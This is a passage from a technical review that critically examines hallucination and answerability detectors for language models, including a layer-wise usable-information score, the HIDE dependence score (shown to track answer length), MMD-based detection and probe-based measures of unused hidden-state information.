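At the last layer, the passage raises the token's probability from 1/16 to 1/2, a gain of 3 bits. The sum over layers is lower because the passage makes the first layer's prediction slightly worse.

Kim and colleagues' score can be negative, although they state that, like usable information, it can't be. Their own examples include values as low as −7.7. Xu and colleagues' guarantee that usable information is never negative holds when the best predictor is picked from a family that allows the input to be ignored. Kim and colleagues use one pretrained model as it is and assume that it is already the best predictor. With a single frozen model, there is no option to switch to a predictor that ignores a distracting passage. For the same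 reason, an irrelevant passage need not score zero.

The sum isn't an amount of information. Each layer adds its output to a running total that it passes to the next layer, so neighbouring layers often contain much of the same information, and the sum counts it repeatedly. If a passage lowers a token's surprise by 2 bits at each of 32 layers, the score is 64, even if the token's surprise was only 10 bits to begin with. The calculation also doesn't compare one layer with the next, so it doesn't support Kim and colleagues' interpretation of a low score as a sign that information was lost in transmission between layers.

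### The experiments

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and two sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3 (3.8 and 14 billion). Most of their main results come from the smallest model. They used three reading-comprehension datasets: CoQA and QuAC, which contain conversations about a passage, and CondaQA, which has 14,182 question–answer pairs about passages with negation. They balanced the data so that half the questions were answerable.

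The baselines included the model's own replies, the probability it gave to its answer being true, the entropy of its output, and semantic entropy. Two others used the gain from the passage at the first layer alone and at the last layer alone. The charts show that the layer-wise sum had the highest AUROC on all three datasets, but they don't give exact values.

The score takes little compute, equivalent to 1.01 to 1.16 forward passes per question. The method runs the model twice, but the second run leaves out the passage. With a 300-token passage and a 10-token question, the model processes 320 tokens instead of 310, or 1.03 times as many. Semantic entropy takes more compute because it needs several complete answers for each question.

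However, the comparison was unfair to semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies over repeated attempts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their task leaves little room for such variation. If a model replies "unknown" ten times out of ten, semantic entropy is zero, and in a test of answerability this counts as confidence that the question has an answer. The layer-wise score did better here, but that doesn't show it would also do better at finding wrong answers.

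Llama 3 did better than the larger Phi-3 model, a result that is also hard to reconcile with how the score works. Kim and colleagues attribute it to Llama 3's greater readiness to reply "No" when asked whether it can answer. That would explain a difference in the accuracy of the models' replies, but it can't directly affect the score, which isn't calculated from those replies.

### The score and the answer

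The calculation stops at the end of the question, so every answer to the same passage, question and instruction gets the same score. If a passage gives a scientist's birth year as 1903, and the model answers "1903" on one run and "1930" on another, both answers get the same score. A model that misreads a helpful passage will therefore give a false answer with a reassuring score. When a model correctly declines to answer an unanswerable question, the score should still be low, and the evaluation counts this as a successful detection even though the model did not hallucinate.

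When a question comes without a passage, the two runs are identical, so the score is zero whether or not the model knows the answer. The method therefore can't detect whether a model lacks a fact that it should have learned in training.

The score measures how much the passage helps to predict the question, which is closer to relevance than to answerability. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) gives an example from SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions were written to look plausible. The passage explains that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question asks what came after Early Gothic. The passage doesn't contain the answer, but it makes the words "Early Gothic" much easier to predict.

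Relevance can still be a useful clue. *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) uses a similar score, log₂ p(question | context) − log₂ p(question), computed only at the model's output. When the researchers moved the relevant information to different positions in the context, this value and answer accuracy rose and fell together. In their theory, the value equals the log odds of a correct answer plus a constant, provided that the question is independent of the context whenever the model answers wrongly. That assumption is unrealistic, because a model that invents an answer in the Early Gothic example has still received a question closely tied to the passage.

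### What the instructions change

Kim and colleagues also claim that the score captures how ambiguous a prompt is. They give the following values for two questions about a story in which a fish named Asta finds a bottle. The story gives the fish's name but doesn't reveal whether anyone was excited.

| Added instruction | "What was the name of the fish?" | "Were they excited?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this answerable?" | 0.2 | −0.4 |
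| Open-ended, with a "don't know" option | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| None | −6.8 | −7.7 |

The answerable question scores higher in every row, by 0.6 to 0.9. But changing the instruction can change the score by about 7, so a threshold chosen for one instruction would not work for another. A higher score also doesn't mean a correct answer when the instructions differ. The model named the fish correctly with no instruction, when the score was −6.8, but got the same question wrong with the "don't know" option, when the score was −0.7.

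Including the instruction's tokens in the average explains the higher scores more simply than Kim and colleagues' interpretation, which is that clear instructions make the model more certain. They append the instruction to the question, and these models process text from left to right, so the instruction can't alter the hidden states of the question's tokens. Those tokens must have the same surprise at every layer with or without the instruction, so any change in the score comes from the added tokens. For example, if a seven-token question averages −6.8 and a seven-token instruction averages zero, the combined average is −3.4, although the model has processed the question in the same way.

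With the instruction "Is this question answerable?", the average score over 100 examples was 0.322 for answerable questions and 0.321 for unanswerable ones. With "Do you like your answer?", the averages differed by 0.184. If the score reflected the model's judgment of whether it could answer, one would expect the first instruction to separate the groups better. The sample is small, but the result also suggests that an instruction's wording affects the score for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

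### Is it worth summing all the layers?

Kim and colleagues give several reasons for using every layer. The gain from the passage rises and falls from layer to layer, so measuring it only at the last layer leaves out information. They argue that middle layers process the context and suppress noise, and that a disruption at any point can affect everything after it. The two measures also rank the datasets differently, with CoQA having the lowest gain at the last layer but the highest sum. Leaving the last layer out of the sum also made the results worse, which they attribute to that layer's unusually large gains and losses.

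The sum's higher AUROC is evidence that the last layer alone isn't the best choice. The other observations are ambiguous, because fluctuations between layers may come from the logit lens rather than the model. *Darkness Visible* (2026) used 204,800 tokens of text to measure how often the logit lens and the tuned lens each ranked the correct next token first in a 12-layer model.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
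|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

In the first half of the model, the logit lens found the right token at most about half as often as the tuned lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) likewise concludes that the logit lens's top predictions in early layers are hard to trust. Most of these predictions are tokens outside the 1,000 most common, probably because there are so many of those less common tokens.

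Some of this error cancels in the layer-wise score. If the lens underestimates a token's probability by a factor of 1,000 both with and without the passage, the difference is unaffected. But Belrose and colleagues measured the lens's bias for or against particular tokens as an average over many texts, so the error may still differ between the two runs.

Early layers can also outweigh the rest, because surprise has no upper limit. In the three-layer example, suppose the first layer's probability with the passage falls from 1/262,144 to 1/2,097,152. Both probabilities are negligible and the model's output hasn't changed, but the first layer's gain drops from −2 to −5 bits, and the total from +2 to −1. A plain sum weights this change the same as an equally large one near the output. Repeating the experiment with the tuned lens would show how much the score depends on these early-layer readings.

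Lavi and colleagues' experiments suggest that a single well-chosen layer may be enough to detect unanswerable questions. They find a direction by subtracting the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones, then score each question by how far its hidden state points in that direction. The best layer was 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B. Combining two directions from different layers improved F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, by only 0.19 percentage points on average after they adjusted the thresholds. The main practical advantage of the layer-wise sum is that it doesn't need labelled questions, which their method needs to find the direction and the layer.

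### SQuAD, Natural Questions and trained probes

Kim and colleagues also tested the score on SQuAD, where its accuracies were 74.8% and 76.4%, and on Natural Questions, where they were only 55.9% and 57.3%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if the two classes were balanced, as they were in the main tests. A probe on the last layer did about as badly on Natural Questions, at 55.2% and 56.3%.

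Natural Questions takes its questions from a search engine but pairs each with a Wikipedia paragraph, so it again tests for missing context rather than what the model remembers. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the probe, built the unanswerable examples by replacing the right paragraph with the most similar other one from the same article. If Kim and colleagues used this version, relevance would help little, because both kinds of question have a closely related paragraph. In SQuAD, the questions themselves differ, and the unanswerable ones may include names or details that the passage doesn't mention, which would lower the score.

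The near tie with the probe is less impressive than it looks, because probes have done much better elsewhere:

| Method | Measure | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, layer-wise score | Accuracy | 74.8%, 76.4% | 55.9%, 57.3% |
| Slobodkin and colleagues, last-layer probe, three models | F1 | 83–90% | 86–88% |
| Lavi and colleagues, one direction, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | 83% | 79% |
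| Lavi and colleagues, one direction, Gemma-3-12B | Accuracy | 84% | 81% |

Slobodkin and colleagues used older models, and their Natural Questions results need careful reading because about 69% of the test questions were unanswerable. A detector that always answered "unanswerable" would have an F1 of 82%. Lavi and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so their accuracies, calculated from the detection rates they report for each kind, are a better comparison. These accuracies suggest that the information was present, and that either the probe in Kim and colleagues' rerun or the setup around it was weak. Kim and colleagues accept that methods trained on labels may do better than theirs.

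Slobodkin and colleagues also tried telling the model that a question might have no answer. On Natural Questions, this raised the F1 of Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, from 5.7% to 85.6%. However, F1 on the answerable questions fell by about 8% on average across models and datasets. Adding this one sentence to the prompt is still a baseline that any detector of unanswerable questions has to be measured against.

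Besides classifying hidden states, both groups changed them. When Slobodkin and colleagues erased the linear traces of answerability from the first answer token's state in Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, its F1 at recognizing unanswerable SQuAD questions fell from 50.1% to 31.2%. Lavi and colleagues added their direction to the hidden state, and at the highest strength the models declined to answer 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction clearly influences whether a model answers, but adding it doesn't make the model better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

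### Later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the layer-wise score. Lavi and colleagues mention it as related work but don't run it. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) lists it among methods that combine layers but leaves it out of its comparisons.

In the closest later evidence, *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested 12 hypotheses that unanswerable questions cause some mismatch inside the model, for example between attention and gradients or between the trajectories of different layers. None gave a usable detector, whereas a single direction in the hidden states did. The paper attributes this to the signs of unanswerability moving together through the model, which leaves no split between components to detect. This counts against Kim and colleagues' explanation of their score, that messages fail to pass properly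 from one part of the model to another. It doesn't count against summing over layers, since signals that agree can still be summed, but if the layers agree, summing them adds less than it would if each contributed something new.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested trained probes for answerability on six models. The probes transferred well between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require several facts, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90. But in conversations where the user supplies missing details over several turns, the same probes failed to detect when a question had become answerable. Probes trained on such conversations succeeded, but so did a classifier that used only word counts. A passage that shares words with a question will usually make those words easier to predict, so the layer-wise score should also be compared with a simple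 count of shared words to show how much of its performance comes from that overlap.

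## Does a weak link between prompt and answer representations signal hallucination?

Unlike the layer-wise score of Kim and colleagues, HIDE, a detector that Chatterjee and colleagues posted in June 2025, takes the answer into account. It is based on their decoupling hypothesis, which predicts that a hallucinated answer's hidden states will barely depend on the prompt's.

HIDE measures the dependence between prompt and answer representations with a modified form of HSIC, a kernel measure that is zero when two variables are independent. It does well on several benchmarks, but a calculation from its published formula suggests that its score mostly reflects the number of tokens in the answer.

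### How HIDE works

1. The model generates one answer as usual, and HIDE keeps the hidden states of the prompt and the answer at the middle layer.
2. KeyBERT, a keyword-extraction tool, ranks the words of the prompt and, separately, those of the answer. HIDE takes the top n tokens from each list. The number n is 20, or the length of the shorter text if that is below 20.
3. A Gaussian kernel gives the similarity of every two selected prompt tokens, and of every two selected answer tokens.
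4. A formula combines the two sets of similarities into one score.
5. If the score is below a threshold, HIDE flags the answer as a hallucination.

Chatterjee and colleagues used labelled answers to find the best threshold for each model and dataset. The average was 0.12.

### The reported results

The experiments covered six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The faithfulness questions came from RACE (English exams for Chinese students) and SQuAD, and the factuality questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer, measured by ROUGE-L, was above 0.5. A second version of the test instead required a sentence similarity above 0.9.

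The baselines included perplexity and an energy score, which need only one answer. Others needed five: lexical similarity compares the wording of the sampled answers, and EigenScore measures how spread out their hidden states are. These are the AUROCs for the base version of Llama-3-8B, with correctness judged by sentence similarity:

| Detector | Answers needed | RACE | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
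|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Energy score | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Lexical similarity | 5 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| EigenScore | 5 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| HIDE | 1 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Chatterjee and colleagues report that HIDE achieved an average relative gain in AUROC, across all models and datasets, of about 29% over the best single-answer baseline and about 3% over the best baseline that samples several answers. HIDE also took about 51% less time than the sampling methods. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for example, it took 1.6 seconds per question, compared with 3.4 seconds for EigenScore.

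The 29% is less impressive than it sounds because some of the single-answer baselines ranked answers backwards. Reversing a score with an AUROC of 0.27 gives an AUROC of 0.73, so a reversed energy score would have beaten HIDE on TriviaQA in the table above. But reversing it wouldn't work for every model, since the unreversed energy score reached 0.92 on TriviaQA with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

HIDE's lead over EigenScore is small and depends on how answers are labeled as correct. When Chatterjee and colleagues counted only exact matches with the reference as correct, HIDE's AUROC averaged 0.72 over all models and datasets, compared with 0.71 for EigenScore. EigenScore had the higher average for three of the six models.

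HIDE does poorly on TriviaQA, where it scored between 0.58 and 0.66 with the four Llama models, while EigenScore scored at least 0.76 with each. Chatterjee and colleagues blame very short answers. When asked in which country *Captain Corelli's Mandolin* is set, Llama-3-8B correctly replied "Greece", a single token, and HIDE gave the answer a score of zero, the same as for a complete hallucination. The researchers suggest using perplexity instead in such cases. The formula shows that longer answers can have the same problem.

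### Tokens without partners

HSIC never compares an x with a y directly, so it can detect a link only through how the samples are paired. Prompt and answer keywords have no natural pairing, so HIDE pairs them by rank, matching the prompt's top token with the answer's top token, the second with the second, and so on. For the question of who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, with the answer "Heath Ledger", this pairs "joker" with "Ledger" and "bat" (the first piece of "batman") with "Heath". The model's computation gives no reason to treat "bat" and "Heath" as a joint observation.

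The arbitrary order can change the result a good deal. Suppose HIDE selects three tokens from each text. The prompt's first two tokens have a similarity close to 1 with each other and close to 0 with the third. If the answer's tokens follow the same pattern in the same order, the formula gives 0.12. If the two similar answer tokens are instead the second and third, it gives −0.02. The hidden states are the same in both cases, and only KeyBERT's ranking of the answer's tokens differs.

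Chatterjee and colleagues prove that their score converges to the true HSIC as the number of tokens grows. The proof relies on the convergence of the standard estimator, which assumes that each pair is drawn from the joint distribution of X and Y. Two separately ranked keyword lists don't satisfy that assumption. The number of tokens also never exceeds 20, so a result about very large numbers of tokens offers little reassurance.

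### What the formula gives

The standard unbiased estimator of HSIC doesn't work for fewer than four pairs, so Chatterjee and colleagues changed its denominators. Let K hold the similarities between prompt tokens and L those between answer tokens, both with zeros on the diagonal. Define

- T = the sum of Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ over all i and j
- S_K and S_L = the sums of all entries in K and in L
- C = the sum over tokens j of (the total of column j in K) × (the total of row j in L)

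The two estimators are then

standard = [T + S_K S_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2C / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

HIDE = [T + S_K S_L / n² − 2C / n] / n²

With one token, K and L contain nothing but a zero, so HIDE's score is always 0. With two tokens, the formula reduces to

¼ × (similarity of the two prompt tokens) × (similarity of the two answer tokens)

The paper derives both results itself. The two-token score can't reflect a link between prompt and answer, because it stays the same when the answer tokens are swapped between the prompt tokens they are paired with. In the Joker example, the score depends on how similar "joker" is to "bat" and how similar "Heath" is to "Ledger". A wrong name whose two tokens are as similar to each other as "Heath" and "Ledger" would get the same score.

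For longer answers, consider a case where the true dependence is known to be zero. Let every two prompt tokens have the same similarity, a, and every two answer tokens the same similarity, b. Knowing how alike two prompt tokens are then tells us nothing about their partners, and the true HSIC is 0. The terms in HIDE's formula are

- T = n(n − 1)ab
- S_K S_L / n² = (n − 1)²ab
- 2C / n = 2(n − 1)²ab

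They add up to (n − 1)ab, and dividing by n² gives

HIDE = ab(n − 1)/n²

This is 0.25ab for two tokens, 0.16ab for five and 0.0475ab for 20. With the original denominators, the three terms cancel exactly, so the standard estimator gives 0 for any n it allows. The changed denominators leave a remainder that shrinks roughly as 1/n. The estimator may still converge for very large n, but with 20 tokens or fewer the remainder can be the whole score.

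So if the similarities vary little, a longer answer gets a lower score, and HIDE is more likely to flag it. The exception is a one-token answer, which gets the lowest score.

### The published scores follow answer length

Whether this matters in practice depends on how much the similarities vary in real hidden states. The paper gives six worked examples from Llama-3-8B, with the selected tokens and scores, so readers can check this directly. The fourth column assumes that every similarity is 1.

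| Question | Answer | n | (n − 1)/n² | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who plays the Joker? | Heath Ledger | 2 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| What is the Japanese share index called? | The Nikkei | 4 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
| Which college do the Bruins belong to? | University of California, Los Angeles | 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Who played Solomon in *Little House on the Prairie*? | Jonathan Gilbert, in a full sentence | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
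| Who was the man behind the Chipmunks? | Ross Bagdasarian, Sr. | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Who can't commit civil disobedience? | Someone who isn't a citizen of the country | 19 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

All six scores match to within 0.001. One can predict them from the number of tokens without running the model or knowing what either text is about.

The last answer repeats "civil", "disobedience" and "person" from the prompt but has the lowest score. "Heath Ledger" has the highest score, though it shares no words with its question. A threshold of 0.12 separates the first three answers from the last three, but so does flagging every answer with eight or more tokens.

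The Chipmunks answer shows that such a rule can penalize a correct answer. The model named Bagdasarian, and the reference answer, "David Seville", was his stage name. The selected tokens include "album" and pieces of "Songbook", which don't appear in the printed answer. Apparently the model kept writing after naming him, and the extra text lowered the score.

The thresholds have the same pattern as the six examples, which could be unrepresentative on their own. Chatterjee and colleagues list the best threshold for each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, to two decimals. If scores depend only on n, they can take only certain values: 0.19 for four tokens, 0.16 for five, 0.14 for six, 0.12 for seven, 0.11 for eight, and so on. All 24 thresholds are among these values, ranging from 0.08 to 0.19. None is 0.13, 0.15, 0.17 or 0.18, which no answer length produces.

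The likely cause is the kernel's width. A Gaussian kernel computes exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between two hidden states and γ sets the width. If d² is 100 and γ is one millionth, the similarity is 0.9999, so two tokens can score as nearly identical even if their meanings differ a great deal.

### Robustness for the wrong reason

Chatterjee and colleagues varied most of the design choices and found that HIDE's AUROC hardly changed. They take this as a sign of robustness. A score that depends mainly on length would produce the same results:

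- **The layer.** The AUROC was almost flat across all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B and all 42 of Gemma-2-9B. They infer that the dependence signal is spread throughout the network. But the number of tokens is the same at every layer.
- **The kernel's width.** Performance was stable for γ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³ and fell sharply from 0.1 upwards. With γ at 0.1 and d² at 100, the similarity of two different tokens is about 0.00005, which pushes every score towards zero and erases the effect of length.
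- **The choice of tokens.** They replaced the keywords with the strongest directions in each set of hidden states, which don't correspond to particular tokens at all. The results were nearly identical. This change destroys whatever meaning the pairs had but keeps n.
- **The token limit.** Raising the limit from five to ten improved the AUROC, and gains tailed off at 15 to 20. With a limit of five, all answers of five tokens or more have the same n, so the score can't tell a five-token answer from a 20-token one.

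The most informative comparison is with the ordinary biased HSIC estimator, which subtracts row and column averages. Its largest value was 2.74 × 10⁻¹¹, because almost nothing remains after the subtraction when all similarities are nearly equal. It was also worse at detecting hallucinations than the altered score. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the altered score separates the two kinds of answer better. But the ordinary estimator may have done worse because it lost the contribution of length, and with numbers this small, rounding errors may also have affected its results.

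Answer length may not fully explain the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Differences in the fifth decimal place can still rank two answers of the same length, and those differences come from the hidden states. The published results don't show whether these differences carry any useful information.

### Why length could look like a hallucination signal

In question answering with short references, correct answers tend to be short, and a model that lacks the answer may write a longer one. Labels based on ROUGE-L strengthen this link between length and hallucination because they penalize long answers even when they are correct. For example, "The Joker was played by Heath Ledger" scores only 0.25 against the reference "Ledger", so it would count as a hallucination.

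In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a detector and the labels share such a bias. They show that random labelling errors make an AUROC noisier without favouring any detector, whereas errors that correlate with a detector's score systematically raise or lower its AUROC. In their experiments with four models and four datasets, answer length alone competed well with dedicated detectors when the labels came from word overlap or sentence similarity, as they do in HIDE's main results, but ranked last when another language model judged correctness.

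*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple statistics of answer length, such as the mean and standard deviation, often match or beat more sophisticated detectors on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. So length may help predict errors, at least for short factual questions. That would make HIDE a usable detector in those settings, but it wouldn't support the decoupling hypothesis. HIDE would also be a poor choice for tasks where good answers are long.

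### The defence, and the tests that would settle it

Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that changing the denominators introduces bias. They call the result a "valuable and usable heuristic" for the relative strength of dependence and justify it by its performance. That is a reasonable defence of the score as a detector, since it needn't estimate anything in particular to be useful. But a high AUROC can't show that the score measures dependence when answer length could also explain the result.

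Two experiments would decide between them. The first is to shuffle the pairs, either by randomly reordering one list of selected tokens or by swapping in the prompt of an unrelated question with the same n. HIDE's AUROC should fall towards 0.5 if it measures a link between prompt and answer, and barely change if it measures length. For two-token answers, we already know that reordering doesn't change the score, because the formula gives the same result for either order.

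The second experiment is to compare only answers of equal length. For example, each hallucinated answer with 14 selected tokens could be matched to a sound answer that also has 14, to test whether HIDE still ranks them correctly more than half the time. An even easier check is to report the AUROC of (n − 1)/n² alone next to HIDE's, which requires only the generated answers, not hidden states. The paper includes none of these tests. Whoever runs them should also have people or a language model judge correctness, so that the labels don't favour short answers.

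Nobody appears to have published such a test since. *PARALLAX*, a comparison of 22 detectors, doesn't list HIDE among the published methods it evaluates.

### A direct comparison of the two texts

The closest parallel to HIDE avoids the pairing problem by using a different measure. Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev (2025), in *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, treat the prompt's tokens and the answer's tokens as two clouds of points and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them:

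MMD² = (average similarity within the prompt) + (average similarity within the answer) − 2 × (average similarity between prompt and answer)

The last term compares prompt tokens with answer tokens directly, so the tokens don't have to be paired. MMD measures the distance between the two sets of token representations, not their statistical dependence, but it is a fair test of whether hallucinated answers drift away from the prompt. Oblovatny and colleagues used the outputs of up to six attention heads, selected with labelled examples, instead of whole hidden states.

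The researchers expected hallucinated answers to be farther from the prompt, but at first they found that these answers tended to be closer, both on SQuAD and on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved documents. Hallucinated answers also repeated the context about as much as sound answers did. The researchers proposed that a correct answer requires more transformation of the input, while a hallucination may be a superficial rephrasing. In the current version of the paper, hallucinated answers are instead farther from the prompt. This version also compares each distance with those from resampled data, which puts texts of different lengths on a common scale from 0 to 1. The new result is closer to the idea behind *Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025), which assumes that a hallucinated answer brings in information absent from the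 prompt and looks for the resulting mismatch in attention patterns.

The method's success varies widely between tasks. On SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.93 for Mistral-7B, 0.78 for Llama-2-7B and 0.94 for Llama-2-13B. On summaries of news articles, it was 0.60, 0.53 and 0.55 for the same models. A weak link to the prompt may therefore be a better sign of hallucination when the answer is a phrase from a short passage than when the model has to condense a long text.

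The direction of the effect also depends on which attention heads are used. Oblovatny and colleagues tried selecting heads without hallucination labels, using datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. Heads chosen with SNLI gave Llama-2-13B an AUROC of 0.94 on SQuAD, but heads chosen with MNLI, a similar dataset, gave 0.43. The same switch lowered Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.41. An AUROC below 0.5 means that answers without hallucinations tend to look more detached from the prompt than hallucinated ones.

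## Do hidden states hold information about correctness that the output does not show?

To find out whether a model had the right answer but failed to give it, researchers measure how much a hidden state reveals about the correct answer and whether the output reveals less. Comparing the model's answer with its prompt can't show whether the model had the right answer. If the output reveals less than the hidden state, some errors happen because the model didn't use information it had, and a detector that reads hidden states might catch errors that the output gives no sign of.

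The correct answer and the correctness of the model's answer are different variables. With four equally likely candidates, a hidden state can hold up to 2 bits of information about which one is right, but at most 1 bit about whether the model's choice is right. For example, a state could indicate that "Seattle" is the wrong answer for the capital of Washington without indicating that "Olympia" is the right one.

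### Available and used information

Karim and colleagues study what they call procedural hallucination, in which the prompt fully determines the correct answer, as in their task of recalling the value of KEY1, but the model outputs something else. Let V be the correct answer, H the hidden state from which the model is about to answer, and Y the candidate to which the model gives the highest score. Available information is the mutual information I(V;H), and used information is I(V;Y). They define routing efficiency as used information divided by available information.

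The model computes Y from H, so by the data processing inequality the ratio lies between 0 and 1. A low value means the hidden state contains the answer but the output mostly does not reflect it.

Suppose there are four equally likely candidates. A probe on the hidden state picks the right one 90% of the time, while the model's output is right 40% of the time. If the errors fall evenly on the three wrong candidates, the mutual information with the correct answer is

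I = log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

where M is the number of candidates, ε is the error rate and h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. This gives 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or 1.37 bits, for the probe and 2 − 0.97 − 0.95, or 0.08 bits, for the output. An accuracy of 40% yields so little because guessing already gives 25%. The ratio is about 0.06.

That figure compares the output with one particular probe. The prompt determines the answer, so the exact available information is the full 2 bits, even in a model with random weights. Dividing by 2 bits lowers the ratio to 0.04. Under this literal definition, routing efficiency is the output's information divided by a constant, so it does not measure anything about the hidden state. To be useful, "available" has to mean available to a specified probe, which makes available information a kind of usable information.

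The same objection applies to a theorem in the paper, under which available information shrinks geometrically with the distance between the key and the question. The derivation assumes a chain of steps that each lose a fixed share of the information. But a deterministic model that keeps all prompts distinct loses none, and attention can access the key directly. The answer can still become harder for a simple probe to read as the distance grows.

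### Fano's inequality

The formula above assumed evenly spread errors. Without that assumption, Fano's inequality still limits how uncertain the correct answer can be once we know the output:

H(V|Y) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1)

To determine V from Y, we need to learn whether Y is wrong, which takes at most h(ε) bits on average. If it is wrong, we also need to learn which of the other M − 1 candidates is right. Subtracting the total from log₂ M gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so we can use a model's error rate to calculate the minimum information its output has about V.

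The true value can be much higher than the lower bound from Fano's inequality. A model that always names the candidate after the correct one in the list (B when the answer is A, C when it is B, and so on) is never right. But its output determines the correct answer, so its "used information" is the full 2 bits, while the lower bound is only 0.42 bits. A high value therefore doesn't imply that the model answers well.

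Such cases also show why dividing the output's lower bound by the probe's does not give a bound on routing efficiency. In the four-candidate example, suppose the output is still right 40% of the time, but its errors for each correct answer are always the same, such as B whenever it misses A. Its information is then 1.03 bits instead of 0.08. If the available information is 1.37 bits, the ratio is 0.75. With evenly spread errors and 2 available bits, the ratio is 0.04. The output's and probe's accuracies are compatible with both ratios. Showing that routing efficiency is low requires an upper bound on the used information and a lower bound on the available information. With four candidates, the used information can be estimated directly from a table of outputs against correct answers. With 50, that table has 2,500 cells, more than the 800 trials that Karim and colleagues ran per condition.

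### The experiments on lost keys

Each trial had about 50 candidate words, and the filler repeated the competing word 12 times to distract the model. In a second task, one key took three values in turn, and the model had to give the first. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, with mutual information measured in bits (maximum 5.6).

| Task | Tokens per stretch of filler | Output correct, all trials | Fano lower bound (bits) | Last-layer probe correct, error trials only | Same formula (bits) |
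|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 25.5% | 0.6 | 73.9% | 3.3 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 0 | 39.0% | 1.3 |
| First value | 256 | 7.4% | 0.1 | 35.4% | 1.1 |
| First value | 512 | 0% | 0 | 12.4% | 0.2 |

Karim and colleagues call the last column a proxy rather than a bound, because the correct words may not be equally common among the error trials. The two columns in bits also cover different trials, so their ratio doesn't estimate routing efficiency.

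The right word became readable mostly in the second half of the model. For the two keys with 256 tokens, the probe was right 2% of the time on the embeddings, which is no better than guessing, and 8% at layer 18. The model's output projection is also a linear map, applied to the last layer's state after normalization. So a linear map can recover the right word from the vector on most of the failed trials, but the model applies a different map.

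This may be partly because the right word was a close runner-up. At 256 tokens, its logit trailed the strongest competitor's by an average of 1.0 to 1.8, depending on the run, making the competitor roughly three to six times as likely. A probe can learn to discount the repeated word, but so could someone who looked at the output probabilities instead of only the top choice. At 512 tokens, the competitor was hundreds of times as likely, so the probabilities would be harder to use.

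### Present is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose one coordinate encodes the correct answer, but every later weight multiplies it by zero. A probe could read the answer perfectly from that coordinate, even though deleting the coordinate wouldn't change any output. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the hidden state and observing the effect on the output, as Slobodkin and Lavi and their colleagues did with answerability.

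Karim and colleagues used activation patching, running the model on a prompt with random filler, where it usually succeeds, and on the same prompt with distracting filler, where it fails. They copied the output of one attention or feed-forward layer from the first run into the second and measured how much of the right word's lost lead over its competitor this restored. Patching a single late attention layer restored up to 18% of the lost lead in Qwen2.5-3B, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B and 36% in Gemma-2-2B (all instruction-tuned). Copying the last layer's feed-forward output moved Qwen and Gemma further from the right word. This is causal evidence that late attention helps carry the answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the pattern the probe detects.

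Restating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. The model can evidently do the task when the answer is nearby. But the restatements supply the answer again, so we can't infer from the improvement whether the original hidden state held enough information to answer correctly.

### Hidden knowledge

In these tasks the answer is in the prompt. For facts that a model learned in training, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful comparison. It pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal states ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its token probabilities.

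One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The two correct and four wrong candidate answers formed eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B's probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly. Its probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was right ranked five correctly, and a linear probe on the hidden states ranked all eight correctly.

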